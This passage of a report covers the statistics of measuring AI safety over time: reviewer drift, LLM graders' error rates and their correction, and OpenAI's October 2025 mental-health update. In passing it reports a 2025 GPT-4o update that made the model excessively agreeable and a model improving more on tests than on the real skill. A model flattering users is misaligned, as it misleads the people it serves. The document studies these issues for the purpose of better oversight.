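They then test whether $q$ is zero, meaning that the true level never moved and all remaining differences are sampling error. The test compares how well the model fits with the best value of $q$ and with $q = 0$:

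$$LR = 2\left[\ln L(\hat q) - \ln L(0)\right]$$

A large $LR$ is evidence against zero drift. However, a variance cannot be negative, so zero lies at the edge of its possible values. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains that an estimate can then err in only one direction, and that the usual reference distribution is wrong. With one such parameter and no drift, the best estimate is exactly zero about half of the time, and $LR$ is then zero too. Zhang and Esposito therefore halve the usual p-value.

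| Intervals where the level may jump freely | Typical drift in one week (standard deviations) | 95% interval | p-value for zero drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| The three with updates | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 | below 0.001 |
| Those three and two in late May | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.151 | 0.50 |

The test rejects zero drift, and removing the updates does not reduce the drift. Most of the movement happened in periods with no logged update. The largest shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last update.

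With this jump also included in the model, the estimated drift is zero. Zhang and Esposito conclude that the index moved in a few steps. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because they picked the late-May intervals after seeing the jump there, only eight intervals remain, and the upper limit of 0.151 is about twice the drift they started with.

Nobody knows what caused the jump. The firm may have changed a setting that its log does not cover, or the vendor may have altered the voice model without changing its name. The mix of applicants also changed, with software jobs rising from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The reviewer correction may also exaggerate the jump a little. B was unusually close to A in the 1 June batch, so correcting for the average gap makes that batch look about 0.13 better than it did on A's scores alone.

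### Judging an update against the drift

Zhang and Esposito compare the two batches before each update with the two after it. At the April update the index rose by 0.20. Given a typical drift of 0.086 in one week, the index would usually move about 0.12 at random between those two pairs of batches, and sampling error is about 0.07. Combined in quadrature, these come to around 0.14, so the rise is only about one and a half times the change that would be typical without any update. The rise of 0.12 at the 29 July update is smaller than the typical random movement. The index did not change at the 16 July update, but only one batch falls between the two July updates, so the data can barely separate their effects.

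The April rise has a p-value of 0.29 if recordings in the same batch can move together, as they would under drift. A naive calculation that treats every recording as independent gives 0.008.

Logged dates also allow a placebo test. The vendor publicly launched a new model on 23 April, but micro1 kept using the old version, so the launch should have had no effect. The index moved by 0.02, which is mildly reassuring, but the late-May jump shows that it can also move a lot on dates when no change was expected.

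The same drift rate limits how long a baseline stays useful. If the last measurement has variance $P$, a forecast $h$ weeks later has variance $P + qh$. Zhang and Esposito calculate that after about five weeks without reviews, the uncertainty would be as large as the April change. That estimate is very loose (1 to 21 weeks), but for an agent like this one, a baseline from the previous quarter would be a poor guide to what would have happened without an update.

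Even a perfectly measured step would show only the combined effect of everything that shipped. In April the index rose while critical failures increased by 4.7 percentage points. The new prompt may have improved the conversations while the new voice model broke the sound, but their effects can't be separated because both shipped on the same date. A fault that overwrote some recordings may also have produced apparent failures. Testing the parts separately before release doesn't always solve this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model excessively agreeable.

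### What each comparison can identify

Zhang and Esposito include a table that sets out what they estimate and what each estimate depends on. In simplified form:

| Quantity | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer severity | Different reviewers on the same batch | No reviewer gets systematically harder recordings |
| Agent's quality over time | Batches, after removing reviewer effects | Each batch contains a similar mix of interviews, and standards stay fixed |
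| Change at an update | Two batches before and two after | Nothing else changed at that time |
| Drift rate | Movement beyond sampling error | The level moves at random, as in the model |
| Effect of the evaluation programme | None available | A causal estimate would need a comparison without evaluation |

The last row concerns whether paying people to review recordings made the agent better. Zhang and Esposito claim that it did, but not by how much. The index rose while the programme ran, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the firm evaluated the agent throughout and never deliberately varied the amount of evaluation, so nobody can say how good the agent would have become without the reviews.

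The reviews may not have caused the improvement at all. No entry in the code log cites a reviewer's finding, and engineers did not make more changes just after reviews came in. 63% of changes fell within a week of a completed review, against 67% expected by chance. The engineers might have made the same repairs without the reviews. The evidence does support the conclusion that the agent improved, and the tickets, which came from outside the review process, corroborate it.

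Zhang and Esposito recommend measuring the programme's effect by recording which finding prompted each change and deliberately varying the amount of evaluation over time. Evaluating only some groups of users would not help, because every group receives the same repaired agent.

### Using the method for rare harms

Overlapping reviewers, logged dates and a drift estimate would all be useful for measuring harm, but samples of this size would be too small. At a harm rate of 40 per 100,000 conversations, all 2,611 recordings together would contain about one harmful case. A company would need either an automated grader to search far more conversations or a sample that deliberately includes many suspicious ones, weighted to recover the overall rate.

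It would also have to measure reviewers' severity on the harm itself. Reviewer B was much stricter than A on the index but flagged critical failures less often in the same batches, by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Correcting B's harm labels for B's strictness on the index would therefore push them in the wrong direction.

The correction for a rare harm should also scale with the harm's rate rather than be a fixed number of percentage points. B flagged 7.2 points fewer critical failures than A in the first batch they shared, but from mid-July, when failures were rarer, the two differed by less than a point. This pattern would be expected if B flags a constant fraction of what A flags. In that case, subtracting the average gap corrects too little when failures are common and too much when they are rare. Modeling the logarithm of the rate would handle this better, as would the model that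 Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, in which a reviewer's severity shifts the log-odds of a rating. Batches with no harmful cases would need a model for counts, since zero has no logarithm.

The assumption of constant severity is also weaker for rare harms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets became rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and the shift was larger if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, other researchers have found that people instead stretch the category to include milder cases.

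So if safety training makes harmful conversations rarer, reviewers may start to miss more of them, which would exaggerate the improvement, or flag milder ones, which would hide it. These experiments compared conditions where targets appeared in about half of the trials with conditions where they appeared in 1% to 30%, so they provide little evidence about a fall from 40 to 30 per 100,000. They are more relevant when reviewers see a sample chosen to include more suspicious conversations.

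Overlap cannot detect this problem if all reviewers shift together. A company could instead mix old conversations into each new batch, with the dates removed, and check whether the old ones still get the same labels. It could also keep the share of harmful examples in each batch roughly constant.

Automated graders need the same checks. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with human reviewers of hate speech and found systematic differences in severity. Zhang and Esposito would treat each new version of such a grader as a new reviewer, which means running the old and new versions on the same conversations before comparing their rates.

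## A content platform's prevalence estimates: when the grader changes

An automated grader's error rates may change whenever the vendor updates the model behind it or an engineer rewrites the prompt. The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used language-model graders daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe how the system works in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), and how they try to keep changes in the grader from being mistaken for changes in harm.

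They define *prevalence* as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of views that item $j$ received, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. This rate measures violations in content posted by Pinterest's users rather than in a model's outputs, but the same methods would work for a deployed model. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so the published evidence consists of relative figures and simulations.

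### Sampling rare violations

Suppose a platform has a million items, each viewed once, and 1,000 of them violate a policy. The platform can label only 10,000 items. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 10 violations, and the estimate would typically be off by about a third.

Now suppose an automated risk score picks out 10,000 high-risk items, and these include 800 of the violations. The platform labels 5,000 items from each group and then weights each one by the number of items it stands for:

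| Group | Items | Violations | Labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| All others | 990,000 | 200 | 5,000 | about 1 | 198 | about 200 |

The sample now contains about 40 times as many violations, and the estimate is still right on average, but the typical error falls only from 32% to about 20%. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the second group, where finding two violations instead of one adds 198 to the estimate.

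Pinterest uses a continuous version of this. In its production settings, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon)$$

where $s_j$ is a risk score from the models that enforce Pinterest's policies, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. If $p_i$ is the probability of drawing item $i$, the estimate from the sample is

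$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Dividing by $p_i$ undoes the oversampling, so a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone.

To calculate an interval, Dobi and colleagues measure how strongly each draw pulls on the estimate:

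$$e_i = \frac{C_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i - \hat\theta), \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{s_e}{\bar a\sqrt m}$$

where $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the $e_i$, $\bar a$ is the average of $C_i/p_i$, and $m$ is the number of draws. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. They also use a *bootstrap*, in which a computer redraws the day's sample from itself many times and records how much the estimate varies. This works better when a few items have very large weights.

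These intervals account only for random sampling error. If the grader makes the same kind of mistake every day, the estimate can be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

### What the simulations tested

Dobi and colleagues tested the sampling on an artificial population of 300,000 items with a true prevalence of 0.482%. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items. Using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone, and raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. But raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Violations then made up 20% of the sample, but a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

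They also made the risk score worse at separating violations from harmless items, as might happen if the scoring model became outdated. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate on average, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration.

All of these tests used the true labels, so they show that the method works when the *risk score* changes. A separate analysis calculates the bias that a grader with fixed error rates would cause. None of the tests replaces the grader partway through a series.

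### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves alone. If $\theta$ is the true rate, the observed rate $p$ combines correct flags with false alarms:

$$p = \text{sens}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{spec})(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

$$p = (\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)\,\theta + (1 - \text{spec})$$

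and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. They estimate the two error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled.

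Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1% and the grader's sensitivity is 80%. The company then installs a new grader whose specificity is 99.95% instead of 99.9%. Per million conversations:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged (of 1,000) | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless conversations flagged (of 999,000) | 999 | about 500 |
| Observed rate | 0.18% | 0.13% |
| Corrected rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

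The observed rate falls by 28%, although the model is as harmful as before. The correction recovers the true rate in both periods only if the company uses each grader's own specificity. If it corrects the new rate with the old specificity, it gets 0.037% and reports that harm fell by about 63%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 28%.

For rare harms, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If sensitivity had risen from 80% to 90% and specificity had stayed at 99.9%, the observed rate would have risen by only about 6%. This is why Pinterest writes its grading prompts to keep false alarms low, as long as the grader still catches enough violations.

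Even a grader that never changes can understate a real improvement. If harm fell by half, to 0.05%, the old grader would still wrongly flag almost 1,000 of every million conversations, so the observed rate would fall by only 22%, from 0.18% to 0.14%. The company could not fix this by multiplying the observed rate by the share of flags that proved correct in the past, because that share also falls when harm becomes rarer.

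Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or once the gap between the grader and human reviewers approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. In the example above, the false alarm rate is more than half of the observed rate, so the correction would apply.

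### A new model can change the grader's error rates

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the outputs as well as on the grader. For example, a grader may often mistake harmless crime fiction for real advice. If a more capable model wrote fiction that was easier to recognise, false alarms might halve. Specificity would then rise from 99.9% to 99.95% and the observed rate would fall by 28%, as in the table, even though the grader had not changed.

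Capability drift can therefore look like grader drift. An analyst who checks the flags against human labels would see the grader's error rates change and might wrongly attribute this to a grader update. Safety training could have the same effect if it changed the model's style. The change would belong to the intervention or capability term in the equation for a changing rate, because the grader is the same in both periods.

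Lee and colleagues' correction requires the grader to flag harmful outputs at the same rate in the calibration set and the new data, and likewise for harmless outputs. They note that an answer's length and style may influence a grader, which would break this condition. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that lets the error rates differ between kinds of output.

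Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared calibration can fail badly. He had two language models grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions whose correct answers were known. He summarised each grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by this measure. If a grader has the same error rates on two models' answers, the observed difference between the models is the true difference multiplied by this measure.

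On biology questions, the error rates differed widely. One grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and the other scored 0.53 and 0.18. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler corrected both models with one shared calibration, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate with the first grader and 22 points less with the second. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores also wrongly put Gemma behind, but by a smaller margin of about 12 points.

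Calibrating the first grader separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Separate calibration is correct in principle, but a poor grader can make the interval too wide to be useful.

Fiedler compared models from different families and graded correctness, not harm. Two successive versions of one model may differ less, so 33 points is not necessarily a typical error. But a modest difference can matter too. On mathematics questions, the graders' quality differed less between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind even though the models were practically tied.

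Some evidence suggests that style affects safety graders in a similar way. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for chatbot behaviours that might harm users psychologically. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, a language-model grader flagged 26.7% of responses for claiming to have a physical body. Of the flagged responses, 77.1% contained role-play actions between asterisks, compared with 25.1% of the others. Akpinar and colleagues could not tell without more human labels whether the grader was detecting real claims or misreading fiction. If it was misreading fiction, a new model that wrote more role-play actions would appear more harmful.

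### Pinterest's safeguards

Pinterest *pins* its grader to one fixed version of the model where the vendor allows it. It also records the model, prompt and policy versions behind every label. Before a grader goes into use, and again when the model changes, Pinterest tests it on a *gold set* of items that policy experts have labelled. The rate from the grader's labels must also be close to the rate from a majority vote of three human reviewers.

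The grader needs a check whenever its model or prompt changes. Models differ a lot. In one policy area, the individual models' sensitivity varied by up to 18 percentage points. A change of prompt can matter even more. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, a companion paper on the gold set, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with two prompts. Its sensitivity was 10.3 points below that of a single human reviewer with the first prompt and 13.5 points above with the second. The second prompt also raised the false alarm rate by 17 points.

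Tian and colleagues run two further checks, which separate the two ways that error rates can change:

- They rerun the same model and prompt on an old, fixed version of the gold set. The items are the same, so a change in the results points to a technical fault or an unannounced change in the grader.
- They run the grader on newly added items. If it does worse on these but not on the old ones, the content has probably changed.

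An AI company could do the same with outputs from its old and new models. If the grader's errors stay the same on the old model's outputs but differ on the new model's, the change of model probably caused the difference.

A gold set may still be too small to detect a change that matters. With 1,000 harmless items, the old grader in the example would raise about one false alarm and the new grader one or none. The test would show no clear difference, even though the switch moved the published rate by 28%. Pinterest's gold sets contain many borderline items, which should reveal more errors per label. But the error rates on these sets therefore differ from those on ordinary content, so they can't be used directly in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

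Pinterest sends human reviewers a random part of each day's sample and weights the results to represent all views. It also alerts an engineer if the weekly rate moves by more than a set amount. The team then regrades the same items and asks experts to check the flagged items that influence the estimate most. If the grader caused the change, the team corrects the estimates for the affected days.

In three policy areas, with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest expects to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. This assumes the best case, where each day's error is independent of the previous day's. In many policy areas, the daily movement comes less from sampling than from grading decisions and changes in topics, and labelling more items would not reduce either.

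### Very rare harms

To make the correction, the company must know the false alarm rate to within a small fraction of the harm rate. Suppose people label 10,000 conversations from ordinary traffic as harmless, and the old grader had flagged 10 of them. Its estimated false alarm rate is 0.1%, but the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives the corrected harm rate of 0.1% a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.18%. Narrowing the interval to between 0.08% and 0.12% would take around 150,000 labels.

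If the grader's specificity were 99.96%, false positives alone would account for a measured rate of 40 flags per 100,000 conversations. If the specificity measured on the calibration set were lower, the formula would give a negative harm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, sets negative results to zero. Its classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative examples, so any observed rate below about 3.2% became zero. That was adequate for a common outcome, but a company could not use a calibration set of this size to estimate a harm rate of 0.1%.

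Having people check the flagged conversations takes less work, since every false alarm is among them. In the example, reviewers would confirm about 44% of the old grader's flags and 62% of the new grader's. Multiplying these shares by the observed rates gives 0.08% in both periods, correctly showing no change. With 500 flags from each period, the random error would be about 5% or less of each rate.

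But this check can't find the harmful conversations the grader missed. In the example, 200 of these are among roughly 998,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about one. If the new model's harmful answers were also harder to recognise, the confirmed rate would fall and the company might never learn why. Weighted sampling could help if the company had a risk score that didn't miss the same kinds of conversations as the grader.

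Dobi and colleagues expect wide daily intervals for very rare violations, and suggest labelling more items or pooling a week of data. This reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the error from false alarms if the grader stays the same.

### Regrading stored outputs

Suppose a company replaces its model and its grader in the same week, and the observed rate falls from 0.18% to 0.13%. If it has kept a sample of the old model's outputs, it can run the new grader on them:

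- If the new grader also flags 0.13% of the old outputs, the change of grader explains the whole drop.
- If it flags 0.18% of them, the drop comes from the new model or from different traffic.
- If it flags 0.15%, each explains part of the drop.

When Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors on the same 6,237 chatbot responses, the share flagged ranged from 14.9% to 37.8%. A usable baseline therefore needs the old outputs as well as the old rate. Pinterest stores its samples with their weights and periodically regrades older ones so that rates stay comparable when its policies and prompts change.

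A random archive of 10,000 conversations would contain only 18 flags from the old grader and 13 from the new one, too few for a reliable comparison. A weighted archive of the same size would contain many more, but the company would need to store the probability of drawing each conversation to convert the results back into a rate for all traffic.

If the archive includes human labels, the company can also measure the new grader's sensitivity and specificity on the old outputs without paying for new labels. But regrading old outputs doesn't show how the grader performs on the new model's outputs. If the new model's style causes fewer false alarms, the measured rate will fall even when the same grader labels both sets, so the company still needs people to label some of the new outputs.

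Archiving private conversations reduces users' privacy, and a company that deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period, as Anthropic does, has to choose and label the sample before then. If it has kept only the 0.18% figure, it can't work out later what rate the new grader would have produced.

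## OpenAI's October 2025 update for sensitive conversations

A company that stores model outputs can apply one grader to two models, but the result still depends on the test conversations. Developers often build safety tests from conversations that an earlier model handled badly, which can make the next model look better than it is. OpenAI partly used such tests to assess its October 2025 update to ChatGPT.

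On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that retrained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. The report covers conversations that suggest psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and *emotional reliance*, meaning an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

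### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI drew on three kinds of evidence, which do not all compare the new model with the same old one:

| Area | Production traffic, against GPT-5 of 15 August | Difficult tests: share of responses that comply, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer failures | 27% and 92% | 39% fewer undesired responses (677 rated) |
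| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% and 91% | 52% fewer (630 rated) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 50% and 97% | 42% fewer (507 rated) |

The headline range comes from the production column, which describes real use of ChatGPT. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the drop to both the improved model and "additional safeguards". It reports only percentage reductions, without the underlying rates or margins of error.

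The rates of bad replies must be very low, because OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a tenth of the replies to those messages fell short in August, that was one bad reply per 100,000 messages, and a 65% reduction would leave about one per 290,000. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system, and that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

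The clinicians were psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model. Their ratings therefore can't show what changed between August and October. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### The August and October versions, category by category

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions of GPT-5 Instant on 13 categories of difficult conversations. Each score is the share of responses that an automated grader did *not* flag as breaking OpenAI's policies. The last column gives the change in the share of flagged responses.

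| Category | 15 August | 3 October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | −95% |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% | −90% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | −44% |
| Sexual, exploitative | 78.5% | 91.0% | −58% |
| Sexual, minors | 90.6% | 95.9% | −56% |
| Illicit, non-violent | 72.0% | 80.0% | −29% |
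| Hate, non-violent | 80.0% | 85.3% | −27% |
| Personal data | 87.6% | 90.8% | −26% |
| Illicit, violent | 78.2% | 83.4% | −24% |
| Harassment, threatening | 65.3% | 70.6% | −15% |
| Hate, threatening | 78.0% | 79.1% | −5% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | +12% |

The August model's 73% failure rate comes from tests that OpenAI built around cases where its existing models fell short. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the figure does not mean that the model failed 73% of ChatGPT's distressed users.

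The update was not aimed at the last nine categories, but failures still fell in eight of the nine, by a median of 26%, so something more general also changed. It may have been other safety work, capability drift or a side effect of the new training. If this general change cut failures by 26% in every category, mental health failures would have fallen from 73% to about 54% without the targeted training, which would then account for the further cut of 86% from that level. For the two self-harm categories, the same calculation leaves a further cut of only about a quarter.

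The self-harm result is also fragile because it changed when OpenAI published new scores for the same two versions in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* on 12 November 2025. Both versions now score 89.3% on self-harm intent, so the earlier 47% improvement is gone, while the improvement on self-harm instructions grew to 60%. The August version's score on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 68.8%. For mental health and emotional reliance, the reduction in failures remained above 90%. The card doesn't explain why the scores changed. OpenAI may have changed the test conversations or the grader. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's graders changed at some point after GPT-5's original system card.

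### When a test consists of old failures

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on any given prompt, at random. A company runs it once on 10,000 prompts and keeps the 1,000 on which it failed as a difficult test. If the company runs the same model on those prompts again, the model will fail on about 100. Compared with the original 1,000 failures, that looks like a 90% improvement, although the model hasn't changed.

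This is *regression to the mean*. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when tested again, because the first result was partly luck. The remedy is to rerun the old model on the chosen prompts and use that score as the baseline. In the example, the old model would fail 10% of the time on the rerun, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

OpenAI did this for its two new tests, mental health and emotional reliance, which did not exist when the August version launched, so it ran that version on them later. It does not say when it ran the August version on the other eleven tests. But a model graded on failures selected from its own outputs would score close to zero, and none of the August scores is close to that. So plain regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the difference between the two versions.

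A fresh run does not remove every bias, though. Suppose each model always fails on its own fixed 10% of prompts, and the two sets are unrelated. The company again keeps the 1,000 prompts on which the old model failed. In a fresh run, the old model fails on all 1,000 and the new one on about 100. The new model appears 90% better, although both fail on 10% of ordinary prompts.

Most real cases lie between these two examples. Let $p$ be the old model's chance of failing on a given prompt and $q$ the new model's, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ over all prompts. If the company keeps each prompt on which the old model failed once, the expected failure rates on the resulting test are

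$$\text{old model, run afresh} = \bar p + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p}, \qquad \text{new model} = \bar q + \frac{\text{Cov}(p,q)}{\bar p}$$

The variance measures how much the old model's failures are concentrated on particular prompts, and the covariance measures how much the new model tends to fail on the same ones. If both models have the same average failure rate and the same variance across prompts, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so the new model looks better unless it fails on each prompt as often as the old one does.

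Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this bias in tests of language understanding (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*). They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions. The remaining questions were generally harder for all models, especially those built on the same base model as the one used for filtering. Filtering also left a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the correct answer. If OpenAI's selection had the same effect, its tests would contain many borderline cases, where the score depends heavily on how the company defines a good answer.

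According to OpenAI, the test conversations are also typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models. The tests therefore largely measure whether a model can recover from a bad start. A new model could become much better at this and still start going wrong as often as before in ordinary conversations. This may partly explain why Williams and colleagues later found that OpenAI's difficult tests were a poor guide to changes in production.

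The clinicians' comparison is more exposed to regression to the mean. OpenAI says only that the conversations were challenging, not how it chose them or whether GPT-4o generated new answers for the comparison. If they came from GPT-4o's past failures and the clinicians rated those same answers, the comparison would favour the new model, both because the conversations were selected for GPT-4o's failures and because some of those failures would have been due to chance.

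The production estimates should avoid the problem, provided OpenAI sampled sensitive conversations by what the *user* wrote. If its system also selected conversations because the reply looked bad, the estimates would have the same problem.

### What else changed in seven weeks

The two versions of GPT-5 Instant are only 49 days apart, which leaves little time for capability to change. The addendum also gives a rough check on capability with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These results show no sign of a general improvement, though recalling facts is a different skill from noticing despair.

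Other scores also suggest that general capability has little effect here. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 46.6% on the mental health test in November, compared with 94.4% for the October version of Instant. The next version of Instant, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes as "warmer, more intelligent", failed on that test about twice as often as the October version.

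Drift would have to be very large to explain the production figures. Even if it had cut failures by a fifth in seven weeks, other changes would still have had to cut the remaining failures by 56% to reach the total reduction of 65%. But OpenAI also made several changes of a kind that a company can make overnight, and the short interval does not rule out their effects.

One change was in which model answered sensitive conversations. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. By late September the company was testing this routing message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users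 had identified a special "gpt-5-chat-safety" model among the destinations. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began sending these conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead, including when the user had chosen another non-reasoning model.

For example, suppose that in August GPT-5 Instant answered 80% of sensitive messages and failed on 10% of those, while GPT-4o answered the other 20% and failed on 20% of those. The overall failure rate in production would be 12%. If the new GPT-5 Instant answered all sensitive messages in October and failed on 5%, the overall rate would have fallen by 58%, but GPT-5 Instant's own rate would have fallen by only 50%. OpenAI names the August version of GPT-5 Instant as its baseline, which suggests that it left out GPT-4o's replies. In that case, the comparison might understate the improvement, because the October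 version also answered people who had chosen GPT-4o, and their conversations may be harder to handle well.

The baseline was the 15 August version of GPT-5. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes OpenAI's announcement of that version, which made the model friendlier. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But if the friendlier style encouraged emotional reliance, part of the October gain only reversed a problem introduced seven weeks earlier. A comparison with the original GPT-5 from earlier that August would show whether the style had this effect.

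### A new definition of desired behaviour

OpenAI counts a response as a failure if it does not fully comply with the company's *taxonomies*, detailed guides to what a good or bad response looks like. These guides also shaped the training. On the day it announced the results, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section on supporting people's ties to the real world. The company says these revisions mostly made longstanding goals more explicit.

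A revised definition can produce a large improvement without reducing harm. Imagine 100 replies to distressed users:

| | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that could hurt the user | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless replies that omit something the new rules require | 14 | 1 |
| Total failures under the new rules | 20 | 7 |

Failures fall by 65%, but the number of replies that could hurt somebody does not change. Grading both versions under the same rules does not help, because only the October version was trained to follow those rules. The company would need to report serious failures separately.

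The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. He welcomes the update but points out that a compliant answer is not necessarily helpful and may mainly protect the company. Because the clinicians saw much smaller gains, he also suspects that the jump from 27% to 92% reflects overfitting, meaning that the model improved more on the test than at the underlying skill.

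Rating errors could explain part of why the clinicians found smaller reductions, which weakens the evidence of overfitting. The clinicians agreed only about 74% of the time. Two clinicians would agree about that often if each independently misjudged about 15% of good responses and 15% of bad ones. With those error rates, a true fall in bad responses from 20% to 2% would be measured as a fall from 29% to 16.4%, a reduction of 43% instead of 90%. The disagreement may also reflect real differences of opinion, in which case there is no single true rate.

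### How far the evidence supports the claim

There is good evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. When both versions took the same tests, failures in these conversations fell by 90% or more, while failures in untargeted categories typically fell by about a quarter. Selection bias could explain all of this only if two versions of the same model had almost unrelated weaknesses, which is hard to believe.

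The production figures support the same conclusion, and the reductions are large compared with those from later updates. Williams and colleagues give production rates for nine categories of disallowed content across three later updates to OpenAI's reasoning models. The largest fall was by a factor of 2.5, in a category with very few cases, while a 65% reduction is a fall by a factor of 2.9.

But the 65% and 80% figures combine the effect of the training with the effects of any changes in routing, users, graders and other safeguards between the two periods. Williams and colleagues also found that, at the median, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models. A production estimate based on a week or two from each version could therefore be quite inaccurate, and OpenAI does not say which dates its estimates cover. None of the published figures shows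 whether users came to less harm.

### What OpenAI could disclose

Outside critics mostly asked for more data. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, complained in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* that the company had published its figures on users' mental health without comparing them with earlier months. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges or committed to regular updates. Willison found "vanishingly little detail" about what the difficult tests contain. The following disclosures would settle most of the questions above:

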